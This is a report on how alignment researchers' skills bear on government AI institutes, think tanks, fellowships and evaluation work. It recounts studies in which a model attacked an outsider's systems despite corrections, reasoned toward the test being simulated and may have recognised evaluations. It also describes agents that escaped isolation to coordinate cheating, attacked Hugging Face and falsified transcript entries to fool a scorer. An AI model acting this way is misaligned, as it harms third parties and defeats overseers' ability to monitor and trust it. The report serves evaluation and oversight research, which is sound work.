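*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. On a long task, a model's software periodically summarises the work so far, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue while a simulator supplied the internet's replies. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would do harm.

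If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would hurt a real person and was outside the task. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and any rate in that range is worrying.

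The model's reasons were also suspicious. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They think training that rewards finishing tasks may be the cause, but they don't know enough about Mythos 5's training to check.

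### Two zeros that mean different things

The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
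| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Järviniemi and colleagues don't accept that GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 were equally safe or that Anthropic had fixed the problem after Mythos 5, but an official who saw only the percentages would conclude both. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the task were easier. Opus 5.5 stopped for better reasons, but Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. These results can't show whether the newer models behave better or are just better at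 recognizing a test.

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is ambiguous for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. A model that thinks nothing is real might attack more freely than it would on the open internet. The researchers therefore left it out of the first experiment, although they still count its attacks as violations of the task. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model seems to know it is in a simulation, because some models also claim to be in a simulation when they are not.

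This is ordinary work for alignment researchers. A generalist could have commissioned the study, but would have struggled to notice that the two zeros meant different things. The team also had a head start, because in April it had published Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on methods for testing whether models would sabotage safety research. Four of the five people on that paper also worked on the October study. The team finished within three months of the incident, when a government without a team might still have been recruiting one.

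Besides skill, the researchers needed to read the models' full written reasoning and to run the models with their filters against hacking switched off, which required the companies' consent. They exchanged findings with Anthropic throughout, and a few people on each side could read the unredacted records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's study. This cooperation produced better science, but AISI has no legal power to demand access, so a company that disliked a finding could presumably grant less next time.

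### What British officials did with the research

The incident most clearly affected AISI, which tightened its control of internet access and began building monitors that can flag or block a model's actions during a test. The incident's effect on ministers is harder to trace.

On November 29, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read two passages of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In one, the directors warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for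 global action*). Burnham called for nations to agree at the G20 in 2027 that humans must always keep control of AI.

A technical institute could hardly have a more direct route to a head of government than this. The July incident and the October study fit the letter's warning about safety methods, and probably contributed to it. But Burnham had other reasons to act. He told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted the previous week's cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, says a report from his own committee had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier. The prime minister might well have made a similar speech without the study, though perhaps with less confidence.

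Researchers supplied the evidence for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and someone with political experience helped to deliver it. Henry de Zoete, one of the AISI directors who signed the letter, came to AI from politics and business rather than from machine learning. He had advised ministers, including an earlier prime minister, and presumably knew what kind of letter a prime minister would read aloud.

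### Four days at the US center

The American institute began with a similar mix of people. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a lawyer who had advised the White House on economic policy. In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from this period, so the Americans were doing much the same work as AISI, on a small budget.

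In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The center would still test models for national security risks, but would also promote American innovation.

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns to run it. No alignment researcher has come closer to running a government institute. At OpenAI, Burns had studied whether a weak model can supervise a much stronger one, a central question in scalable oversight, and he then worked at Anthropic. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. In Mitchell's milder account,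 Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department picked someone else. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

Unnamed sources told the Post that officials were worried about Burns's time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defense secretary had declared it a supply chain risk. None of the reported objections concerned Burns's competence. He seems to have lost the job because of his experience inside an AI company, which is what Lennart Heim said he most wanted in recruits to AI policy.

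His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and looked much safer. Fall resigned in July after about three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. Arvind Raman, director of the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over as acting director (The Daily Signal, *SCOOP*, 2026). The center still had no permanent director in November.

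CAISI had also stopped publishing. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says that administration officials gave the order in June, after the center had published more than 40 evaluations, and that testing was moving to a classified system run by national-security agencies. The Standing is only a news tracker, but ABC News confirms that publication stopped and that Congress began asking why in August. The staff evidently kept working for a while, and some of their research still reached the public through Britain's AISI, which in late July published a joint assessment with the center of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

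Two former officials told ABC News, on condition of anonymity, that by November officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, but neither side has much evidence yet.

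### How much skill could matter there

A good researcher at CAISSI can still find out something important. The difficulty is getting anyone to use it. In the earlier example, a researcher produced 6 units of policy work a year and a generalist 4. Take those as what the center would produce under each as director, and suppose that the government uses a share *a* of the work under the researcher and a share *b* under the generalist. The researcher is the better director only if

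6*a* > 4*b*, which means *a* > ⅔*b*.

A technical director can be somewhat worse at politics than a well-connected generalist and still be the better choice, but not much worse. If the government would use 60% of the center's work under the generalist, it has to use more than 40% under the researcher. Burns never got the chance to have any work used. Fall, a former official from the president's own first administration, lasted only three months, which suggests that *b* may not have been high either.

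The same reasoning applies to junior staff. If only a quarter of a researcher's 6 units get used, they count as 1.5, and the researcher should take an open job at the center only if *v*, the value of a unit of research, is below 0.15 instead of 0.6. A generalist's output shrinks by the same proportion, so low use makes the center a worse place for anyone with good alternatives, but it doesn't make generalists better suited to it.

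The center's work could still be useful even though it is secret. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models because it was concerned about their ability to help with cyberattacks. This was a far more forceful response to a technical concern than anything the British government has done to an AI company. The public record doesn't show whether the center's staff had a part in the decision. If they did, a handful of people working in private influenced a very large decision. Otherwise, the government acted without consulting its own testing experts, and classified tests that officials don't consult are even less useful than published ones.

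### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require access to them, including their source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

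These powers should make technical judgment unusually valuable. A British researcher who thinks a company's safety test was too weak can publish a paper or ask the company to repeat it, while a European one can help the Commission order access and run a better test. Mistakes would also be more serious, because a company facing a large fine will hire excellent experts to attack the Commission's evidence.

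The European AI Office has more difficulty hiring technical staff than its British counterpart. It began advertising technical posts in 2024, but these were largely fixed-term contracts on the Commission's standard pay scales, which are set with little regard to what machine-learning researchers could earn elsewhere. The posts are also generally open only to EU citizens, which excludes many staff at the leading American and British companies. The Commission planned to appoint a lead scientific adviser to guide the office's technical work, but still hadn't filled the post a year after the office opened.

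A capable European researcher may therefore have a larger counterfactual impact there than at AISI, where the next applicant is probably also strong. But that depends on the Commission using powers it has held for only four months. Nobody can yet judge how its technical staff perform in a dispute with an AI company.

### Too many differences, too few cases

Resources and political backing seem to explain more of the contrast between AISI and the American CAISI than their leaders' talent does. Both began with respected alignment researchers in senior posts, and they ran joint tests in 2024. AISI then kept its funding, model access and freedom to publish, while CAISI lost its permanent leadership and stopped publishing.

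A change of leader doesn't necessarily damage an institute. Adam Beaumont was AISI's director in December 2025, and de Zoete and Burnikell held the job by the following November. In between, AISI's staff investigated a serious and embarrassing incident and published the results, including the institute's own errors. The staff seem to have been protected because ministers of more than one government wanted the institute to exist, and because its researchers could keep working whoever was in charge. A researcher who joins such a team is less exposed than one who becomes its director, because the White House is unlikely to care about a staff scientist's previous employer.

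Three institutes are too few to show how much a leader's background matters. They differ in budget, legal powers, national politics, freedom to publish and distance from the main AI companies, so there are more possible explanations than cases. Comparing people within an institute doesn't solve the problem. Irving and Leung overlapped at AISI, and each may have made the other more effective. CAISI replaced Burns, a machine-learning researcher, with a science administrator, but Burns had no time to do anything, and the center's mission and its relations with the White House were changing throughout. There is also a selection problem, since governments that take AI risk seriously are more likely both to hire strong researchers and to listen to them.

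AISI's next few years may be a slightly better test of whether a famous chief scientist matters more than the standing team. Irving has gone and Leung has stepped back, but much of the research staff remains, under directors with a different background. If the research stays good and ministers keep using it, the standing team was probably more important. If the research gets worse, the cause could be the loss of Irving, the loss of the colleagues who left with him, or companies becoming less willing to share their models.

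## Technical staff in think tanks, campaigns and legislatures

Researchers who leave their field for a think tank, a campaign or a legislature have to persuade people with the authority to make a company repeat a test or withdraw a model, because they can't order it themselves. Their record is therefore good evidence of how persuasive technical knowledge is.

### An institute that thinks alignment is too hard

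The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest alignment research groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed a smarter mind would be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research because it thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction.

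MIRI had become slightly more hopeful about governments. When Malo Bourgon, now its chief executive, attended a closed Senate forum on AI in 2023, the majority leader opened by asking everyone how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

Garriga-Alonso left alignment because it looked easy, and MIRI cut back on alignment because it looked hopeless. Both can be reasonable, because research does the most good when the problem is hard enough to need more work but easy enough for that work to succeed. In the earlier example, a unit of research was worth 0.1 units of policy work if alignment is easy and 2 if it is hard. Suppose it is worth nothing if nobody can solve alignment in time. Someone who gives 40% to "easy", 20% to "hard but solvable" and 40% to "too hard" should then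 value research at

0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.44,

which is below the 0.6 at which the researcher should move into an open policy job. This person isn't convinced by either Garriga-Alonso or MIRI, but should follow them anyway. With these numbers, what matters is whether the chance of "hard but solvable" is below about 26–30%.

The two views lead to different policy jobs, though. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) says MIRI's objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Someone who thinks alignment is easy has little reason to help with that, and would probably rather work on biodefense or preventing a dictatorship. On MIRI's view, success in policy would also make alignment research worth doing again, because researchers would have enough time.

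MIRI had another reason to move that most alignment researchers don't share. In 2020 it had announced that the research program it began in 2017 had largely failed. If a researcher's agenda yields 2 units a year instead of 10, the condition for moving into an open job becomes 2*v* < 6, or *v* < 3. So MIRI's decision could have been right even if alignment research in general was worth more than policy work, and it isn't much of a guide for people whose research is going well.

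One staff member dissented in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's "greater comparative advantage" in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected more from persuading scientific advisers and AI companies than from philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One reader asked whether people hired for technical ability and optimism about alignment could switch to work that needs quite different skills. Another predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research.

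### What MIRI's governance team produced

MIRI dealt with the first of those doubts partly by hiring. In its 2024 end-of-year update, it described new teams and said it wanted a few more communications specialists and technical governance researchers. It expected to spend $5.6 million that year, near the low end of its annual spending over the previous five years, so it was funding the new work largely by cutting back on earlier work. The best-known result of the communications work is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

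The Technical Governance Team does something close to what the dissenter asked for. It has written about what evaluations can and can't establish, and how countries could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. In late 2025 it published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

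The two limits fit together. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them running at 40% of full speed do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. An unmonitored cluster would therefore need

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years,

to reach the banned level. But five such clusters could do it in a year if decentralized training became efficient. The draft would also restrict research that could undermine its limits.

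Choosing these numbers takes knowledge of machine learning and hardware, and people would soon notice if a campaigner made them up. But no government has adopted anything like the draft. As a charity, MIRI can do only limited lobbying, so it depends on other organizations to take such proposals to legislators.

### Dividing the work at AVERI

Miles Brundage left OpenAI and in January 2026 launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates outside audits of the leading AI companies. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes his basic idea, which is that the companies should not be allowed to grade their own homework. AVERI raised $7.5 million, including donations from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder.

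*Miles Brundage*, a profile by the Washington think tank IFP, lists jobs at an Oxford research institute, the US Department of Energy's research agency and OpenAI's policy teams. Brundage did not move into policy from machine-learning research, so he needed people who could do the technical part, and job advertisements for his institute, AVERI, show how he divided the work. Built In Vancouver's *AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI)* lists 14 employees and a research post designing evaluations and audit methods while working with policy, engineering and standards teams. The same site's *Jobs at AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI)* has an open call for people from policy, cybersecurity, auditing, standards, program management and engineering. Applicants have to describe an achievement that changed a company's practices, public policy or their field,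 and formal credentials matter less.

The mix makes sense given what AVERI wants to audit. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed auditing the organizations that build AI as well as individual models. Judging the quality of a company's tests is a researcher's job, but an experienced auditor is probably better at finding out whether anyone had the authority to stop a release, or whether the board saw the same results as the engineers. If governments don't require audits, the pressure may have to come from insurers and business customers, as The Decoder reports, so AVERI also needs someone who knows how to talk to insurers.

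Suppose every audit has a technical part and an institutional part. In a year, a researcher can do 6 technical parts or 2 institutional ones, and a generalist can do 1 technical part or 4 institutional ones.

| Pair | Complete audits per year |
|---|---|
| Two generalists | 1.6 |
| Two researchers | 3 |
| One of each | 4.5 |

In an invented example, a researcher paired with a generalist spends nine months on technical work and three helping with the rest. Hiring a second researcher instead of the generalist would add less, even though researchers are assumed to be more productive overall. The example shows why the second hire at an institute like AVERI should often differ from the first, though AVERI is less than a year old and nobody can yet say whether its audits work.

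### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing toward AI that improves itself, and that the people building it believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By the next day the announcement had over 115 million views, according to Axios. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post published five days after the resignation, put the figure at 169 million.

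Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Lori Trahan called on Congress to act (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). Within three days Axios described Congress as gripped by panic (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Sanders then proposed the ban, with prison sentences of up to 20 years (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). In October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. The council's speaker had invited him (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*).

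The resignation drew a remarkable amount of attention for a single departure, but its effect is much less clear. A senator can introduce a bill without any colleague's support, and Sanders announced his so quickly that he may well have been planning it already.

### The attacks on Coxon's motives

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote the fullest criticism of the press coverage. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon was a long-standing believer in AI doom who joined the companies and timed his departure, rather than a programmer frightened by his own work. Goertzel points to Coxon's 2021 fellowship at a London college for people who want to change how politics works. He also cites a report that Coxon received a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, though he couldn't confirm the amount.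 He doesn't dispute Coxon's technical ability, and says he would have considered hiring him.

According to a forum's repost of *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026), by the news outlet Pirate Wires, unnamed sources said that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organization. Nobody has confirmed this publicly. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, defends Coxon's good faith but thinks human extinction is far less likely than Coxon does. Lambert notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the Wall Street Journal, suspects that he also asked advocacy groups to spread the posts, and considers this normal practice. Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the posts to spread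 so far.

Coxon's finances mostly count in his favor. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he still owns shares in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if governments took his advice. His earlier beliefs don't make his warning false, but they weaken the reading that something inside Anthropic changed his mind. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety, but worried that competition would force it to cut corners later. His posts therefore contained a forecast, and Lambert is right that a record of spotting AI progress early doesn't prove that an insider's next forecast is correct.

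### Expertise or being an insider

Coxon knew a great deal about machine learning, but he wasn't an alignment researcher. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, which makes models more capable. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's main alignment team, got less attention when he resigned in 2024 with a public complaint about the company's safety culture. By paddo's count, Coxon's announcement got 28 times as many views as Leike's, so Leike's had about 6 million. This suggests that people weren't responding to expertise in alignment. Safety researchers had also quit OpenAI and Anthropic publicly in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*), with much less effect.

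All of these people were insiders, so that doesn't explain the difference either. Lambert attributes it to timing. By September the public had heard about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, and on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Coxon had also given up a lot of money, and his own colleagues said he was right. His technical skill got him the job, and the job gave him an audience once people were ready to listen, but a well-read generalist could have written the posts.

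Daniel Kokotajlo studied philosophy, then worked on forecasting at OpenAI, and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. On September 30 he told a Senate subcommittee that AI might fully automate AI research any year now, with about a 50% chance by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). His time at OpenAI evidently mattered more to his invitation to testify than experience training models.

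Legislators did look for experts when they wanted details. For a private briefing of senators on September 16, Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Cotra could offer direct knowledge of what the agents had done, which neither Hinton's fame nor Coxon's resignation could provide.

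An alignment researcher shouldn't plan a career around repeating Coxon's success. A researcher can resign from a leading company in protest perhaps once, most such resignations soon disappear from the news, and the researcher loses access to unreleased models even if the resignation gets lasting attention. An insider who stays can also support someone else's warning, as Hubinger did at Anthropic.

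### Joe Benton's next job

In late August, about two weeks before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, which tests AI systems independently of the companies that build them. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues, much like Coxon, that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. The post argues that even holding AI progress at its present pace would help, and that engineers could probably build the tools to do it. Political will is missing, and so is legal protection for companies that would otherwise risk an antitrust case by agreeing to slow down together.

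Benton argued that the political will won't come while nobody outside the AI companies can see what their most advanced models are doing. A company could lose control of its systems without the public ever hearing about it. Independent assessments would give politicians something to act on, and safety researchers already know how to produce them, so they could help without becoming lobbyists or antitrust lawyers.

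Benton gives up less in this move than people do in the others described here. Benton will use the same skills on much the same problems, for an employer with more freedom to publish. The work's effect on policy will be slow and hard to trace, and it depends on companies continuing to give METR access. But an assessment can be repeated with every new model, unlike a resignation.

### Fellowships in Congress and the agencies

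Most technical people who work for an American legislator arrive through a fellowship. An outside organization selects them, trains them for a few weeks and pays them, usually for a year, while they work as ordinary staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs the oldest program. TechCongress places its fellows mainly in Congress, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service focuses on AI, biotechnology and similar fields.

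| Program | First fellows | Where they work | Placed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS | 1973 | Mostly federal agencies, with a smaller group in Congress | About 4,000 |
| TechCongress | 2016 | Congress | More than 100 |
| Horizon | 2022–23 | Agencies, Congress and think tanks | Dozens |

Because these fellowship programs provide fellows for free, an office doesn't have to give up a legislative aide to take one. The fellow adds a post instead of taking one from a generalist, which makes this case closer to the earlier example with open jobs. But places are limited, so a successful applicant displaces the next-best one, who is usually technical too. One more alignment researcher applying may therefore add little, even if the fellowships themselves are very useful.

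AAAS has reported that 40–50% of its fellows stay in policy work, while others return to their old field or try something new. TechCongress and Horizon both present staying on as the usual outcome, but Heim's impression is that TechCongress fellows often leave for companies such as Google. Both probably happen. The programs' evaluations rely mainly on surveys of what fellows learned and whether host offices were satisfied, and on career records of who is still in government a few years later.

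None of the three appears to have published an evaluation with a proper comparison group, so the retention figures are weak evidence of what a fellowship adds. Suppose 45 of every 100 fellows stay in policy, but 35 of every 100 finalists who narrowly missed a place also end up there. The fellowship would then account for only 10 of the 45. The share of finalists who enter policy is probably high, because people who apply for a year in Congress are already unusually interested in it.

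Following those finalists would be easy, since the programs have their names, but it wouldn't show whether a technical fellow is more useful to an office than a good generalist. To test that, a program with more interested offices than fellows could choose among the offices by lottery, then have outsiders judge the technical quality of the bills and questions from offices with and without fellows.

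Individual successes can't settle the matter either. The physicist Rush Holt held a congressional fellowship in the early 1980s and later spent 16 years in the House of Representatives, where he was one of very few scientists. His career shows what a fellowship can lead to, but he is one of thousands of former fellows.

### Who pays the fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was funding Horizon fellows in congressional offices and agencies that were working on AI rules. Critics feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. They also worried about rules that would favor leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the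 donors.

Horizon replied that it doesn't promote particular policies or tell fellows what to recommend, and that fellows answer to the offices they work in. This is a good answer to part of the criticism, and Politico didn't show that a fellow had changed a bill for a donor. But a funder doesn't need to give instructions if it can influence who gets chosen. A program that looks for people concerned about the dangers of advanced AI will send Congress people who share that concern, and an office with no other technical staff may not notice that it isn't hearing other views.

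Other funders raise the same problem as Open Philanthropy. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through AAAS. An office that turned away everyone with a controversial sponsor might end up with no technical advice. Congress once had a publicly funded alternative, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped paying for it in 1995.

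Goertzel's case against Coxon relies partly on a scholarship from four years earlier, which shows that funding can be used against someone years later. A researcher who wants to advise legislators on AI should expect opponents to look up every grant, and would do well to disclose them first. Moving from the fellowship to a job paid by the legislative office also helps, though it usually means a lower salary.

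## How alignment skills transfer to evaluation and security

Alignment researchers have much more to learn if they move into security than into evaluation, which is almost the same occupation. In the earlier comparison of task shares, the distance from alignment research was about 0.01 for evaluation and 0.47 for legislative work. Including security requires a fifth task, running secure computer systems. If 10% of alignment researchers and 90% of security engineers do this task, and 70% of security engineers program, 20% design experiments, 40% write and 30% negotiate, the distance to security is about 0.33. A researcher with ten years' experience would then lose nearly 18% of their productivity by moving into security, compared with about 10% in evaluation. The task shares are invented, like the earlier ones, and the measure leaves out the years it takes to become as good as an experienced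 security engineer.

### The steps of a dangerous-capability evaluation

Alignment researchers are well prepared for some steps of a dangerous-capability evaluation and poorly prepared for others.

| Step | What an alignment researcher brings | What somebody else has to bring |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threat | A sense of what models may soon be able to do | Knowledge of what holds real attackers back |
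| Build the tasks | Software, and a scorer that is hard to fool | A check that each task is realistic and possible |
| Draw out the model's best performance | Nearly everything | Occasional hints from a specialist |
| Compare the model with people | Analysis of the results | Specialists willing to take the test |
| Judge what the result licenses | A view of how far to trust the test | A view of the likely harm, and of how much risk to accept |

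The first step matters because a model adds little danger if it only helps with something criminals already find easy. Someone who has investigated fraud or break-ins knows which parts of those crimes are hard. A 2024 METR advertisement for a job that was mainly machine learning listed cybersecurity, fraud and authentication as bonus skills that would help in assessing models.

Building tasks without enough of this knowledge can spoil an evaluation. ExploitGym, the set of hacking tasks that OpenAI's agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face, asks a model to break into a program by using one particular flaw. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, according to METR. If the true figure is 35%, a perfect model would score 65%, and a model that scored 52% would have solved

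52 ÷ 65 = 80%

of the tasks that anyone could solve. A reader who didn't know this would think the model much weaker than it is. Finding the impossible tasks takes a security specialist, and even specialists can't always tell whether a flaw is usable.

Drawing out a model's best performance means giving it good tools, enough time, clear instructions and sometimes further training, then finding out why it still fails. Alignment researchers do very similar work every day, so one who is new to evaluation could probably lead it within weeks.

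Comparing the model with people is hard because specialists are expensive and studies tend to be small. Suppose three of five professionals complete a task within a day. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate among all such professionals runs from about 15% to 95%, so a model that succeeds half the time could be much better or much worse than they are. Alignment researchers can do this calculation, but few have experience recruiting professionals and making sure they get the same time and tools as the model.

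A failed test shows little unless the testers tried hard, so the last step also needs a researcher. The result can be expensive for the company. An older post, *METR is hiring ML research engineers and scientists*, describes tests meant to show when a model is good enough at AI research to need security that could withstand attacks by a state. An alignment researcher's expertise doesn't cover how much that security costs or whether the danger justifies it.

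Evaluation also pays better than most policy work. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff* gives a salary range of $285,548 to $503,116. But according to the same advertisement, the research stream that measures models' capabilities is paused, so someone who joins METR for that work may end up doing something else.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

One alternative is to investigate what models have already done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

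METR found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages. Many of the first to look for a way around the rules had an impossible task, so the faulty tasks both distorted the scores and helped cause the incident. The agents divided up the work of cheating, and some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the attempt. Of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, over 90% joined it. They mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, because they expected it to check their transcripts and reject answers they had reached by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers and could have submitted them.

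Several parts of the investigation called for a researcher's habits. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection could make the agents look more intent on hacking than they usually were. The investigators described the problem in their draft, and OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. To check that few were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

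They also had to interpret the agents' reasoning. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer. That is still alarming, but it is a different problem from wanting to deceive the people overseeing them, and telling the two apart is a large part of what alignment researchers study.

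Nobody could have read all the evidence. Even at a million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts come to nearly a billion words, or over 30 years of full-time reading for one person. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model left a large amount of data out of an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. When it described one agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code, it didn't make clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators caught these errors but expect that they missed others, and they can't rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

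They didn't reconstruct the break-in itself in the same depth, and they relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a similar division of labor, in which outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, while METR and Redwood assessed the models' behavior.

Critics objected to both the investigation's method and its terms. flyingpenguin's blog post *METR DFIR Role* objects that a participant in the incident served as the analyst, and that the investigators never got to run the main model involved. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US safety board gets after a plane crash. The objection to the analyst is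 fair, though METR raised it first, and the main findings rest partly on records that people could check. The terms mattered more because they excluded how the behavior arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, perhaps the two things an alignment researcher would most like to know.

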